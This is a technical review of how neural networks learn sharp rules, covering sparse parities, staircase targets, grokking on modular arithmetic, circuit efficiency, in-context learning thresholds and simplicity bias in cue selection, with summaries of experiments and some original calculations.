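With four groups of 100 inputs, solving the equation gives w = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. Halfway to that point, w has grown by 41%, but the 99 other inputs in each group still outweigh it, and the error is above 49.9%. After 99% of the time, w has reached 10 and the error is still about 39%, so most of the improvement comes in the last 1%.

For ordinary ReLU networks, the proof covers less than the experiments. It requires starting weights of ±1, an even number k of relevant inputs, specially chosen schedules for the learning rate and weight decay, and batches of at least about d^k examples, where d is the total number of inputs. With four relevant inputs out of 35, that is about 1.5 million examples. A single step on such a batch reveals the relevant inputs. The experiments succeeded even with one example per batch.

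### A critical number of examples

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained a network on fixed training sets of 10 to 10,000 examples. The network had 512 ReLU neurons and NTK scaling, and the target was again the parity of four inputs out of 35. They measured the overlap m, which is the prediction times the correct label, averaged over new inputs. It is 0 if the network has learned nothing about the rule and 1 if it computes the rule exactly.

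The overlap was close to zero with 100 examples and had risen sharply by 1,000. The fixed-kernel theory for the same network predicts only a slow, smooth rise, and no fixed kernel can exceed an average overlap of 1.9% with 1,000 examples. After the jump, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target. Those nine had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31, while most neurons stayed close to their random starting state. Four neurons are enough to compute this parity, so the solution was close to a single compact rule.

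This training used gradient descent on the whole training set, with weight decay as a regulariser and random noise added to every weight at every step, for up to 7.5 million steps. If it runs long enough, this procedure samples networks as a Bayesian learner would, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain gradient descent would find the rule from 1,000 examples.

Göring and colleagues explain the result in two stages, symmetry breaking and then selection of inputs. Before the jump, weight decay and noise keep each neuron's weights spread evenly over all 35 inputs. The data pull the neurons towards the four relevant ones. If they tilt slightly that way, they correlate better with the target, and the pull becomes stronger. When data are plentiful, the theory reduces this feedback to

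m = (1 − m)·A(m),

where A(m) depends on the average squared correlation between a neuron and the parity, and on the noise. With fixed features, A does not depend on m, so the overlap is A/(1 + A) and changes gradually. If the neurons can move, A grows with m, and beyond a critical point the even spread becomes unstable.

Input selection begins once the symmetry has broken. All neurons are trained on the same errors, but those that happen to be better aligned with the target receive larger updates and align further. As they reduce the remaining errors, the other neurons receive smaller gradients, which weight decay then outweighs, shrinking their weights. Weight decay therefore helps explain why so few neurons carry the rule.

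To test this account, Göring and colleagues compared two versions of their theory. The first treats neurons as independent draws from a shared distribution and applies the same penalty to every input. It predicted roughly when learning starts but greatly underestimated how fast the error falls afterwards. The second adapts the penalty on each input, so that inputs with large weights are penalized less. It closely matched the trained networks. They also prove that, once relevant and irrelevant inputs are slightly imbalanced, the adaptive version can tolerate about √d times as much noise variance, or about six times as much for d = 35 inputs. The match is good evidence that trained networks select inputs, although the theory describes the final distribution of weights, not how training reaches it.

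Greater width makes the rule harder to find here. By an approximate formula in the proof, the largest noise variance at which the network can still find the rule falls like 1/√N, so a network four times as wide tolerates half the variance. At infinite width with this scaling, the theory becomes kernel regression with a penalty, and the jump disappears. However, a moderate amount of noise lowered the number of examples needed.

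### Staircases in the target

A sharp rule is much easier to find if simpler parts of it also predict the labels. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four inputs:

h₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

h₂ = x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The function h₁ has a "staircase" structure. The input x₁ correlates with the label by itself, so neurons soon put a large weight on it. The term x₁x₂ then contributes a gradient to the weight on x₂, equal in size to the correlation between x₁ and whether the neuron is active. That correlation is now large because the neuron already depends on x₁. Each further input becomes easy to find in the same way. With h₂, the network has to find all four inputs at once.

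Their measure of this difference is the leap. Write the target as a sum of products of inputs, and arrange the products in the order that brings in new inputs as gradually as possible. The leap L is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds in that order. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a fully connected network needs about d^(L−1) steps with new examples, or about d steps if L is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that gives:

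| Target | Leap | Steps for d = 35 | Steps for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 35 | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 35 | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 43,000 | 1 billion |

Adding one intermediate term removes most of the data requirement, but it would not help a fixed kernel, whose requirement grows like d⁴ for all three targets.

A rule's length does not determine its leap. The rule "answer yes only if all four inputs are +1" is about as short as parity, and flipping a single input can change its answer. Written as a sum of products, it contains each input on its own as well as every product of them, so its leap is 1, and each relevant input has a correlation of 1/8 with the label. Parity is unusual among short rules because it has no lower-order terms.

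Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons with 100 input variables on a target made of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, where each product includes all the variables in the previous one. The network learned the products one after another, and the error dropped with each one and plateaued in between. Learning the last product, which adds five new variables, took on the order of d⁴ steps, where d is the total number of input variables.

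Only part of the conjecture has a proof. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that for networks with one hidden layer, a leap of 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning in a number of steps proportional to d. For larger leaps, the 2023 proof covers a class of functions of Gaussian inputs. It applies when the two layers are trained separately with modified gradient steps, and it establishes the stepwise pattern only if the leaps get larger as training proceeds.

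The word "nearly" matters for yes-or-no rules. For any set of products, some special coefficients may make learning slower, and the coefficients of a yes-or-no rule are never arbitrary. Consider the rule "copy x₂ if x₁ is +1, otherwise copy x₃", which equals

½(x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃).

Its leap is 1. But if a neuron has equal weights on x₂ and x₃ and none on x₁, the last two terms pull the weight on x₁ equally hard in opposite directions, so the network doesn't learn to use x₁. In practice, random starting weights differ slightly between x₂ and x₃, so the cancellation probably delays learning instead of preventing it.

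### Input distribution, repeated examples and label noise

Parity lacks a staircase only because the inputs are evenly balanced. Suppose each input is independently +1 with probability 75%, so its mean is 0.5. By a calculation original to this report, the covariance between the label and a relevant input is then 0.5³ − 0.5⁵, or about 0.094, while the covariance with any irrelevant input is still zero. The correlation with a relevant input is about 0.11, which equals the random error in an estimate from about 85 examples. With balanced inputs, the comparable figure for the gradient was 120,000 examples.

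This is because each input is now the sum of its mean and a deviation. Multiplying four such sums gives every lower-order product of the deviations, so the parity has a staircase again. But a slight imbalance is not enough. If each input is +1 with a probability of 55%, the correlation is only 0.001, and by the same comparison about a million examples are needed. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently on suitable uneven distributions, including one by Daniely and Malach in 2020.

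Using examples more than once also lowers the number required. A single gradient averages the labels against functions that don't depend on them. On later passes the weights depend on those labels, so training can extract more information from them. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the optimal number of examples in this setting is about d^(L/2), or d if d is larger. For the parity of four inputs out of 35, this is about 1,200 instead of 43,000. The jump that Göring and colleagues saw between 100 and 1,000 examples is of a similar order, but the conjecture leaves out constants and logarithms, so the agreement is only suggestive.

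Barak and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons on fixed training sets, using small batches and weight decay. These networks also learned parities from far fewer than d^k examples. When the set was too small, they never found the rule. At intermediate sizes they first fitted the training examples and found the rule much later, a case of grokking. Stronger weight decay let them learn the rule from fewer examples, but training failed when it was too strong. Both groups used weight decay, so their results don't show how many examples a network needs when it trains on them repeatedly without regularisation.

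*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) gives one argument for why SGD might settle on a shared rule rather than memorise, even without a penalty. It studies whether SGD stays near a solution or drifts away, using the parity of two inputs as an example. If many training examples depend on the same neurons, their gradients point in similar directions. SGD can stay near such a solution at larger step sizes than near one that memorises each example with its own neuron, provided that the loss curves equally steeply around both. The argument depends heavily on this condition. If each example instead has a gradient of the same size in both solutions, the paper's formula gives the same step-size threshold in the two extreme cases, where the gradients are identical and where they are unrelated.

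Random errors in the labels weaken the signal without changing its direction. If a share q of the labels is wrong, every correlation with the label is multiplied by 1 − 2q. At 49%, the signal is 50 times weaker, and averaging the noise away takes about 2,500 times as many examples. Barak and colleagues found that networks of 100 neurons could still learn the parity of three inputs out of 50 at this noise level, although training took much longer. The experiment used new examples throughout, so the networks had no fixed set of wrong labels to memorise. Their success despite the noise also makes it implausible that they work like Gaussian elimination, which fails when even a few labels are wrong.

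### Sharp thresholds in wider models

Learning can jump at a critical number of examples even when the target is smooth. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) study a teacher network whose width N* grows in proportion to d, with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. Each neuron applies a smooth function, such as tanh, to the input along one direction, and some neurons have larger output weights v than others. Nguyen and Barbier ask which of these directions the best possible learner could recover from n examples if it knew everything about the teacher except the incoming weights.

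The learner recovers a direction only if

(n/d)·v² / (label noise variance + current error)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the nonlinearity. As n grows, directions pass the threshold one after another, starting with the most important. The overlap with each one jumps from zero to a finite value, and the error drops a little each time. If the output weights fall like 1/i, the tenth direction needs on the order of 100 times as many examples as the first. With many neurons, these small drops can merge into a smooth power law. In this example, the error falls like 1/√n until the learner has found every direction, and like 1/n after that.

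Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary networks with Adam on a teacher with 100 neurons and 200 inputs. When the trained network had about as many neurons as there were recoverable directions, its error followed nearly the same power laws as the best possible learner's. Beyond a critical width, the error rose again because the extra neurons fitted noise. For teachers with two hidden layers, the theory predicts that nothing is recoverable until n is on the order of the first layer's width times d, when the first layer and the strongest features of the second become recoverable together.

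The derivation relies on unproved assumptions from statistical physics and covers only certain nonlinearities, including all odd ones. Simulations of the best possible learner agreed with it, but they started from the teacher's weights for the recoverable directions, so they do not test whether a learner could find those directions unaided. The model contains nothing like parity. The analysis suggests that thresholds in n also occur in networks much wider than the rule-like solutions above, and that an abrupt improvement with more data is weak evidence that a network has found a single sharp rule.

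### Conditions for finding a single sharp rule

- The features must be able to move. With balanced inputs, any fixed kernel needs a number of examples or features that grows like d^k to learn a parity of k inputs (proved).
- The target should have lower-order terms that lead to the full rule. For learning in about d steps with one hidden layer, a leap of 1 is necessary and, apart from special coefficients, sufficient (proved).
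- If the leap L is larger, training needs about d^(L−1) new examples (proved for some functions of Gaussian inputs under modified training, conjectured in general).
- A parity without a staircase is still within reach if d and k are small. Networks learned parities of up to four inputs out of 30 within 100,000 steps (measured).
- When training reuses its examples, about d^(L/2) of them may be enough (conjectured). For four inputs out of 35, the threshold lay between 100 and 1,000, with weight decay and injected noise (measured).
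- Uneven inputs can replace a missing staircase (proved for particular distributions).
- Random label errors are tolerable if new examples keep arriving, even when 49% of labels are wrong (measured for three inputs out of 50).

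## How memorised answers give way to an exact rule

If a training set contains barely enough examples to determine a rule, a network may fit the examples first and find the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delay in *Grokking*, where they studied tables of operations such as modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, totals start again from zero at 97, so 60 + 50 = 13.

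### The task and the two accuracy curves

The addition table for modulus 97 has 97² = 9,409 cells. Power and colleagues trained small transformers on a random share of such a table and tested them on the remaining cells. The models receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3. The rule is short but sharp, because changing either number always changes the answer.

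Their best-known example uses division instead of addition, again with modulus 97 and half the table for training. Accuracy on the training cells rose close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. On the other cells, it stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million.

The two curves rose almost together when the share of the table was large, but the delay grew quickly as the share shrank. For the table that combines rearrangements of five objects, each percentage point removed between 30% and 25% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so the full drop would make it five to eight times as long.

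Although the formula x³ + xy² + y (modulo 97) is short, the transformers never learned it in the time allowed, even from 95% of the table. Operations that give the same answer when the two inputs are swapped generally needed less data than similar operations that don't.

### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained transformer does modular addition. The transformer had one layer with 512 MLP neurons. It learned from 30% of the addition table for modulus 113, or about 3,800 sums, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It fitted the training sums early but began to solve the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

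The algorithm turns addition into rotation:

1. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Totals above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn leaves the angle unchanged.
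3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all others.
4. The network adds these values over its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would then score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6 (an original calculation). So even this exact rule somewhat resembles an ensemble, although it sums five precise parts instead of thousands of weak ones.

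Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies increased the loss considerably, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

They then tracked the same frequencies through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using these frequencies. From then to about pass 9,400, its answers on the training sums depended increasingly on the five frequencies, while test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The rule therefore formed gradually, as it did in the parity experiments, and accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the competing memorised answers.

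### From a fixed-feature fit to moving features

We would expect a network to memorise answers before learning a rule if it first fits the data with nearly fixed features and changes those features later. For modular addition, a short original argument shows how badly the first stage must do on new sums. In a fully connected network with one input for each possible first number and one for each possible second number, if the features are fixed, the similarity of two sums depends only on how many of their two numbers match, position by position.

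Suppose that 3 + 4 is missing from the training set. The most similar training examples are the sums that start with 3 or end with 4. None of them has the answer 7, because 3 + b = 7 only if b = 4. Kernel regression therefore gives 7 a lower score than the answers that occur among these examples. This is true even if 3 + 4 is the only sum missing, so a network that behaves like kernel regression gets almost every new sum wrong, however wide it is and however many of the other sums it is trained on. A transformer that represents a number the same way in both positions can, however, learn something about 3 + 4 from 4 + 3.

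In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues tested the two-stage account on a simpler problem, in which the target is the square of a weighted sum of d random inputs. Each neuron computes h + (ε/2)h², where h is its own weighted sum of the inputs. In the starting kernel, linear functions have an eigenvalue of 1/d and quadratic ones only 2ε/d². Learning the target with fixed features therefore takes on the order of d²/(2ε) examples, while a network whose features change can learn it from a number proportional to d. If the number of training examples falls between these two amounts, a network that starts with nearly fixed features should generalise late.

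Training used plain gradient descent without a penalty. The network first fitted the labels partly with linear functions, which are useless for this target, so the test error rose. After one or two thousand passes, its neurons began to line up with the right direction and the test error fell.

Raising an output multiplier, which keeps features closer to their starting values, lengthened the delay, and lowering it enough removed the delay. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay, but the final error was lower because the starting features were so poor that the network had to change them.

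In another test, Kumar and colleagues used eigenvectors of the starting kernel as labels. The network generalised at once on the first eigenvector, late on the 70th, and never on the 100th. Late generalisation thus needs both a target that the starting features fit badly and enough data for the network to learn better ones. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) concludes that grokking results from poor initialisation, since starting outside the fixed-feature regime avoids the delay.

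### Why the switch can be sudden

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that the change can be abrupt if the scale of the starting weights, α, is large and the strength of the weight decay, μ, is small but not zero. The proof covers networks in which multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s^L, for some fixed L, usually the number of layers.

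While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights to a scale of about

s = αe^(−μt).

The network stays close to a fixed-feature solution until s is no longer large, which happens at about

t = (1/μ) ln α.

Soon afterwards, training reaches a solution that satisfies the basic conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. When α is large, the first phase ends and training reaches this solution at nearly the same time, so the switch looks sudden on the scale of the whole run.

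Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, while making the starting weights ten times larger adds only 2.3/μ to it. Lyu and colleagues saw both trends in a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the addition table. At the standard starting scale, the network fitted the training sums within a million steps and solved the rest after about ten million steps in total.

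The theorem assumes a starting output of zero and smooth nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU. It does not guarantee that the late solution has the smallest weights, because other solutions can satisfy the same conditions.

The solution a network reaches late in training can be worse than the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues trained diagonal networks, which move from an L2 solution to an L1 solution. Test accuracy rose late to 100% when the label depended on only three of 100,000 inputs. When the label instead depended a little on every input, accuracy reached 100% early and later dropped to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". Longer training therefore helps only if the target suits the later solution.

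The two-stage account doesn't cover every case of late generalisation. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes too. Linear regression uses fixed features, so a long gap between fitting the training data and generalising doesn't by itself show that features have changed.

### Circuit efficiency and a critical number of examples

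*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival account based on how efficiently each solution uses its weights. A circuit here is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into outputs, and one circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large outputs from smaller weights. On this account, the network learns a memorising circuit quickly and a generalising one slowly. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, weight decay then favours it, and the memorising circuit shrinks.

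A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, which takes larger weights, so it becomes less efficient as the number of examples, n, grows. A rule that already gives the right answer for a new example needs no change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than the rule for small n and less efficient for large n, with a critical number of examples at which the two are equally efficient.

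Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this and confirmed both:

- A network that has found the rule should lose it if training continues on a set well below the critical size. They call this "ungrokking".
- Near the critical size, a network may end up with a mixture of both circuits. In one such run, test accuracy rose late but only to 83%, which they call "semi-grokking".

In ungrokking, a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorised answers when it is trained further on a smaller dataset. If that dataset is a subset of the original, the network already gets every example in it right. Slow feature learning could explain why the network took so long to learn the rule but not why it would then lose it, whereas a preference for small weights explains both.

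They also built a toy model in which each circuit is a fixed table of answers and training sets only its strength, g for the generalising circuit and m for the memorising one. The training loss depends on the sum g + m. The weight penalty is proportional to

A g^(2/κ) + B m^(2/κ),

where A and B are the squared weight sizes the circuits need at unit strength, and κ plays the part of the number of layers. For κ = 1 the penalty is a sum of squares, and minimising it for a given g + m gives g/m = B/A. If memorising costs twice as much, the rule supplies only two thirds of the output. For κ = 2 the penalty is linear, and the cheaper circuit takes over completely. This is the same difference as between the L2 and L1 solutions, and again it depends on whether training adjusts one layer or two.

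The two accounts are therefore more compatible than their authors' disagreement suggests. The fixed-feature account explains why the network starts with a poor solution, and circuit efficiency explains which solution weight decay eventually favours. The late phase that Lyu and colleagues analyse is also a search for small weights.

The prediction of a critical size is harder to test precisely, because a network that fails may simply need longer. Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus and the share of the table:

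| Modulus | No generalisation seen | Late generalisation | Immediate generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10–20% (up to about 2,600 sums) | 30–50% (from about 3,800 sums) | 60% or more (from about 7,700 sums) |
| 401 | 5–10% (up to about 16,000 sums) | none seen | 20–30% (from about 32,000 sums) |

If these gaps contain the critical sizes, a larger table requires a smaller share but more examples in total.

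Varma and colleagues predict that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as long as there is some. A result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Their transformers, trained with modulus 53 on 30% of the table (about 840 sums), never generalised at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times stronger. The prediction could still be correct if the transformers with weaker decay would have generalised with more training.

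### Whether regularisation is needed

Late generalisation can happen without weight decay, although two influential papers could give the opposite impression. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation, and the frequencies of the rule did not even start to form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay in some runs, but an L1 penalty on the weights never did. Varma and colleagues build their explanation on weight decay. Other experiments succeeded without it:

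| Source | Network | Task | Share used for training | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | two-layer transformer, Adam | division, modulus 97 | 50% | none | late generalisation |
| Kumar and colleagues | 100 hidden neurons, plain gradient descent | addition, modulus 23 | 90% | none | late generalisation |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1,024 hidden neurons, plain gradient descent | addition, modulus 97 | 40% | none | full but gradual generalisation |
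| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer, Adam | addition, modulus 113 | 30% | none | none seen |
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer, AdamW | addition, modulus 113 | 30% | yes | late generalisation |

Kumar and colleagues' result is especially clear because the overall size of the weights rose during training, so a preference for shrinking weights can't explain that run. They also used plain gradient descent, which rules out any penalty-like side effects of Adam.

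Weight decay still makes a large difference. On the table of rearrangements, Power and colleagues found that networks trained with it needed less than half as much data as those trained with most other changes. Some networks without it did generalise within 100,000 steps, but only when trained on large shares of the table. The failure at 30% in the table above fits this pattern, though the experiments differ in too many ways to establish it. Most plausibly, unregularised training can find the exact rule but needs more data or more time. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also treats weight decay as something that can trigger or speed up the change.

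Weight size is a less convincing cause of grokking than it first seemed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used the way training and test loss depend on weight size to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. Lyu and colleagues object that many common networks can represent the same classifier at any weight size, so size alone cannot determine whether a network generalises. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting weights matter because they keep the features nearly fixed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link as unclear.

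For transformers, the fixed-feature account is in doubt. Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by changing the output multiplier, and they took this as evidence for the account. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) points out a flaw in this test. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by the square of the multiplier, which keeps the early steps comparable under plain gradient descent with squared error. But Adam already cancels the scale of the gradient, so with a multiplier of 0.1 the division makes each step a hundred times larger. In common versions of AdamW, it also makes weight decay a hundred times stronger.

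When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the trend reversed, and larger multipliers led to earlier generalisation. They also found that the features on the training examples changed considerably throughout training. In this setting, the network memorised while its features were already changing, so the fixed-feature regime cannot fully explain the delay.

In their other experiments, normalising the inputs to the MLP layer, which removes differences in their overall size, gave the fastest generalisation of the variants they compared. When they normalised only the inputs that determine where attention goes, the model did not generalise within 10,000 passes. Wherever the normalisation was placed, the models that did generalise found similar wave-like solutions, so its placement affected how long they took to find the rule more than the rule itself. These results all come from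 small transformers trained on modular addition with adaptive optimisers, and they do not contradict the results for plain gradient descent.

### A threshold in the number of training tasks

A related change occurs with in-context learning, a trained model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Raventós and colleagues studied it in 2023 with transformers trained on linear regression. Each prompt contains inputs x with labels y = w·x plus noise, where the hidden weights w define the task, and the model has to predict the label of one more input. During training, each prompt has new inputs, but its w comes from a fixed list.

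When the list has few tasks, the model behaves as if no others exist. It averages the listed tasks' predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the prompt better. Above a threshold number of tasks, it behaves like ridge regression, which fits a new w to the prompt with a mild penalty on large weights. It can therefore also solve tasks that were never on the list.

A one-dimensional example, calculated for this report, shows how far the two predictors can differ. Suppose the list contains only the slopes −1 and +1, the noise has variance 1, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.5. Let S be the sum of the squared inputs in the prompt, and suppose the noise in this prompt happens to be negligible. The first predictor then estimates the slope as tanh(S/2), while ridge regression with a penalty of 1 estimates it as 0.5S/(S + 1).

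| S | Estimate from the listed tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

More examples bring ridge regression closer to the true slope but make the first predictor more confident of a wrong one.

The first predictor is still the best possible one for the training tasks. A model that switches to ridge regression loses some accuracy on them, so low training loss alone cannot explain the switch. As the list of training tasks grows, it covers the range of possible tasks more densely and the switch reduces accuracy less, while storing the list takes up more of the network. This resembles the circuit efficiency argument, with the number of tasks in place of the number of examples.

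The parallel with sharp rules is only partial, because the general rule here is smoother than the memorised alternative. Ridge regression changes smoothly with the labels in the prompt, whereas a predictor that chooses between a few stored tasks can switch abruptly from one to another. Greater variety in the training data can therefore favour a short general procedure without favouring a sharp function.

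## Which rule is learned when several fit the data

The addition table has one short rule and no useful approximation to it, but most training sets can be fit well by more than one rule. For example, colour separates pictures of swans from pictures of bears almost as well as shape does, and fails only on polar bears. Accuracy on similar pictures doesn't show which cue a network uses, but a network that uses colour will label a polar bear as a swan.

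### One easy cue and many harder ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data with 50 coordinates, each of which is enough to determine the label. On the first coordinate, one class lies below −0.1 and the other above 0.1, so a single threshold separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five slabs, so separating them takes four thresholds. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so that no single input to the network corresponds to one of them.

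Shuffling a cue's values among the examples after training breaks the link between that cue and the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 slab coordinates together left its outputs essentially unchanged. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and so did a network of 2,000 neurons trained on data with 249 slab coordinates. Yet when the data lacked the linear coordinate, networks learned the slabs to 100% accuracy from the same number of examples.

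The same thing happened with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A predictor that pooled all 50 cues would also be more robust, since the input would have to change about seven (√50) times as much to change its answer. Averaging several independently trained networks did not provide this robustness, because none of them used the slabs. This is consistent with Hebbar's picture of a broad mixture, because his mixture is of neurons rather than cues. Random neurons respond strongly to a linear combination of the inputs and only weakly to the slab in which a point lies, so a sum of thousands of neurons can still express a single cue.

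The preference for the linear cue can also reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the linear coordinate was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a rule using it alone could be at most 95% accurate, while each of the other coordinates had seven slabs and was enough to classify every example correctly. Networks with one or two hidden layers still used only the linear coordinate and got about 95% of new examples right, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay. They reached 98–99.9% on the training set, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the linear cue got wrong.

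Shah and colleagues prove that, on a simplified dataset with one linear and one 3-slab coordinate, training puts almost all the weight on the linear coordinate. They state that this holds even if the linear coordinate separates the classes by a much smaller margin than the 3-slab one. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer in which training changes only the weights into that layer.

### What networks learn first

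Earlier work on the order of learning suggests why the easy cue wins. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks with plain SGD and no regularisation on tasks such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10. At each stage they compared the network's predictions F with those of a linear classifier, A, using the measure

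I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | A).

The first term is the number of bits that F reveals about the label Y, and the second is the number it adds once we know A. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for.

Early in training, a linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's information about the label. This first phase lasted until the network was about as accurate as the best linear classifier. The network then kept improving, but the information it shared with the linear classifier stayed level. On one CIFAR-10 task, the shared part was 80% of the network's information about the label at the end of the first phase, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

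Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied which properties of the data a network uses first during training. They made three imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest drew each class from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance, and the other two came from increasingly realistic image generators. They trained the same network on each imitation and tested it on real images. With the crudest imitation, the network was as accurate as one trained on the real data for about the first 50 steps. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with the next imitation and 2,000 with the best. So the class means and covariances were enough to explain the network's accuracy over about the first 50 steps.

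Refinetti and colleagues also trained a single neuron, whose decision boundary is always flat. It first relied on the difference between the class means, then also on covariances, and later on higher-order statistics. Training can therefore make a function depend on more complicated properties of the data without making the function more complicated.

This helps explain the slab result. Shah and colleagues chose the proportions of examples in the slabs so that both classes have the same variance along a 5-slab coordinate, and by symmetry they also have the same mean. Along that coordinate, the classes first differ in their fourth-order statistics. By the time training can use that difference, the network already fits the examples with the linear cue, so little gradient remains.

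Abbe and colleagues later described a similar sequence for targets built from products of inputs. But a network may not keep relying on the cue it learns first, because it can add a harder one later if the first leaves enough errors.

### When a longer rule is worth its cost

How many errors are enough? Marty and colleagues answer with an idealised learner that compresses the labels. Suppose a sender has to transmit n labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a rule, which takes D bits, and then whatever is needed to correct its predictions, which takes h bits per label on average. This is a two-part code, with a total length of

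D + n·h.

For a rule that is right with probability q, h = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). A longer, more accurate rule becomes cheaper than a shorter one when

n > (D_long − D_short) / (h_short − h_long).

The following example is original. Suppose three rules are available for the same task. The shortest total for each n is in bold.

| Rule | D (bits) | Accuracy | h (bits) | Total, n = 1,000 | Total, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 100,000 |
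|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 75% | 0.811 | **911** | 8,213 | 81,228 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 95% | 0.286 | 2,286 | **4,864** | 30,640 |
| Long | 10,000 | 99% | 0.081 | 10,081 | 10,808 | **18,079** |

The medium rule overtakes the short one at 1,900/0.525, or about 3,600 examples, and the long rule takes over at about 38,900. A more accurate short rule would stay ahead for longer. If it were right 90% of the time, the medium rule would not overtake it until about 10,400 examples.

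Marty and colleagues estimate D from learning curves. They train networks on growing amounts of data in which only one cue predicts the label. At each size, they measure how many more bits per label the network needs on new examples than the fully trained network does, and they add up this excess. A cue has a short description if a network learns it from few examples. A sparse parity has a short formula, but by this measure its description is long for a fixed-feature network. The theory takes the difficulty of each cue as given and predicts which one a network learns when several predict the label. It doesn't explain why some cues are easier to learn than others.

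They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit always determined the label, and the colour matched the label in 75% of pictures. As n grew, the networks switched from using the colour to using the digit.

In a second experiment, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. The pictures came from two groups in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. A pattern of 32 pixels along the edge of each picture identified its group, and the pattern and colour together gave the exact label. To use this cue, a network had to memorise 100 random patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate n and switched to the pattern and colour when n was large.

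In both experiments, the networks switched cues at close to the predicted sizes. Across many variants, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks moved gradually from one cue to the other instead of jumping as the idealised learner does. They were also trained with weight decay and early stopping, so the match may be looser in unregularised training.

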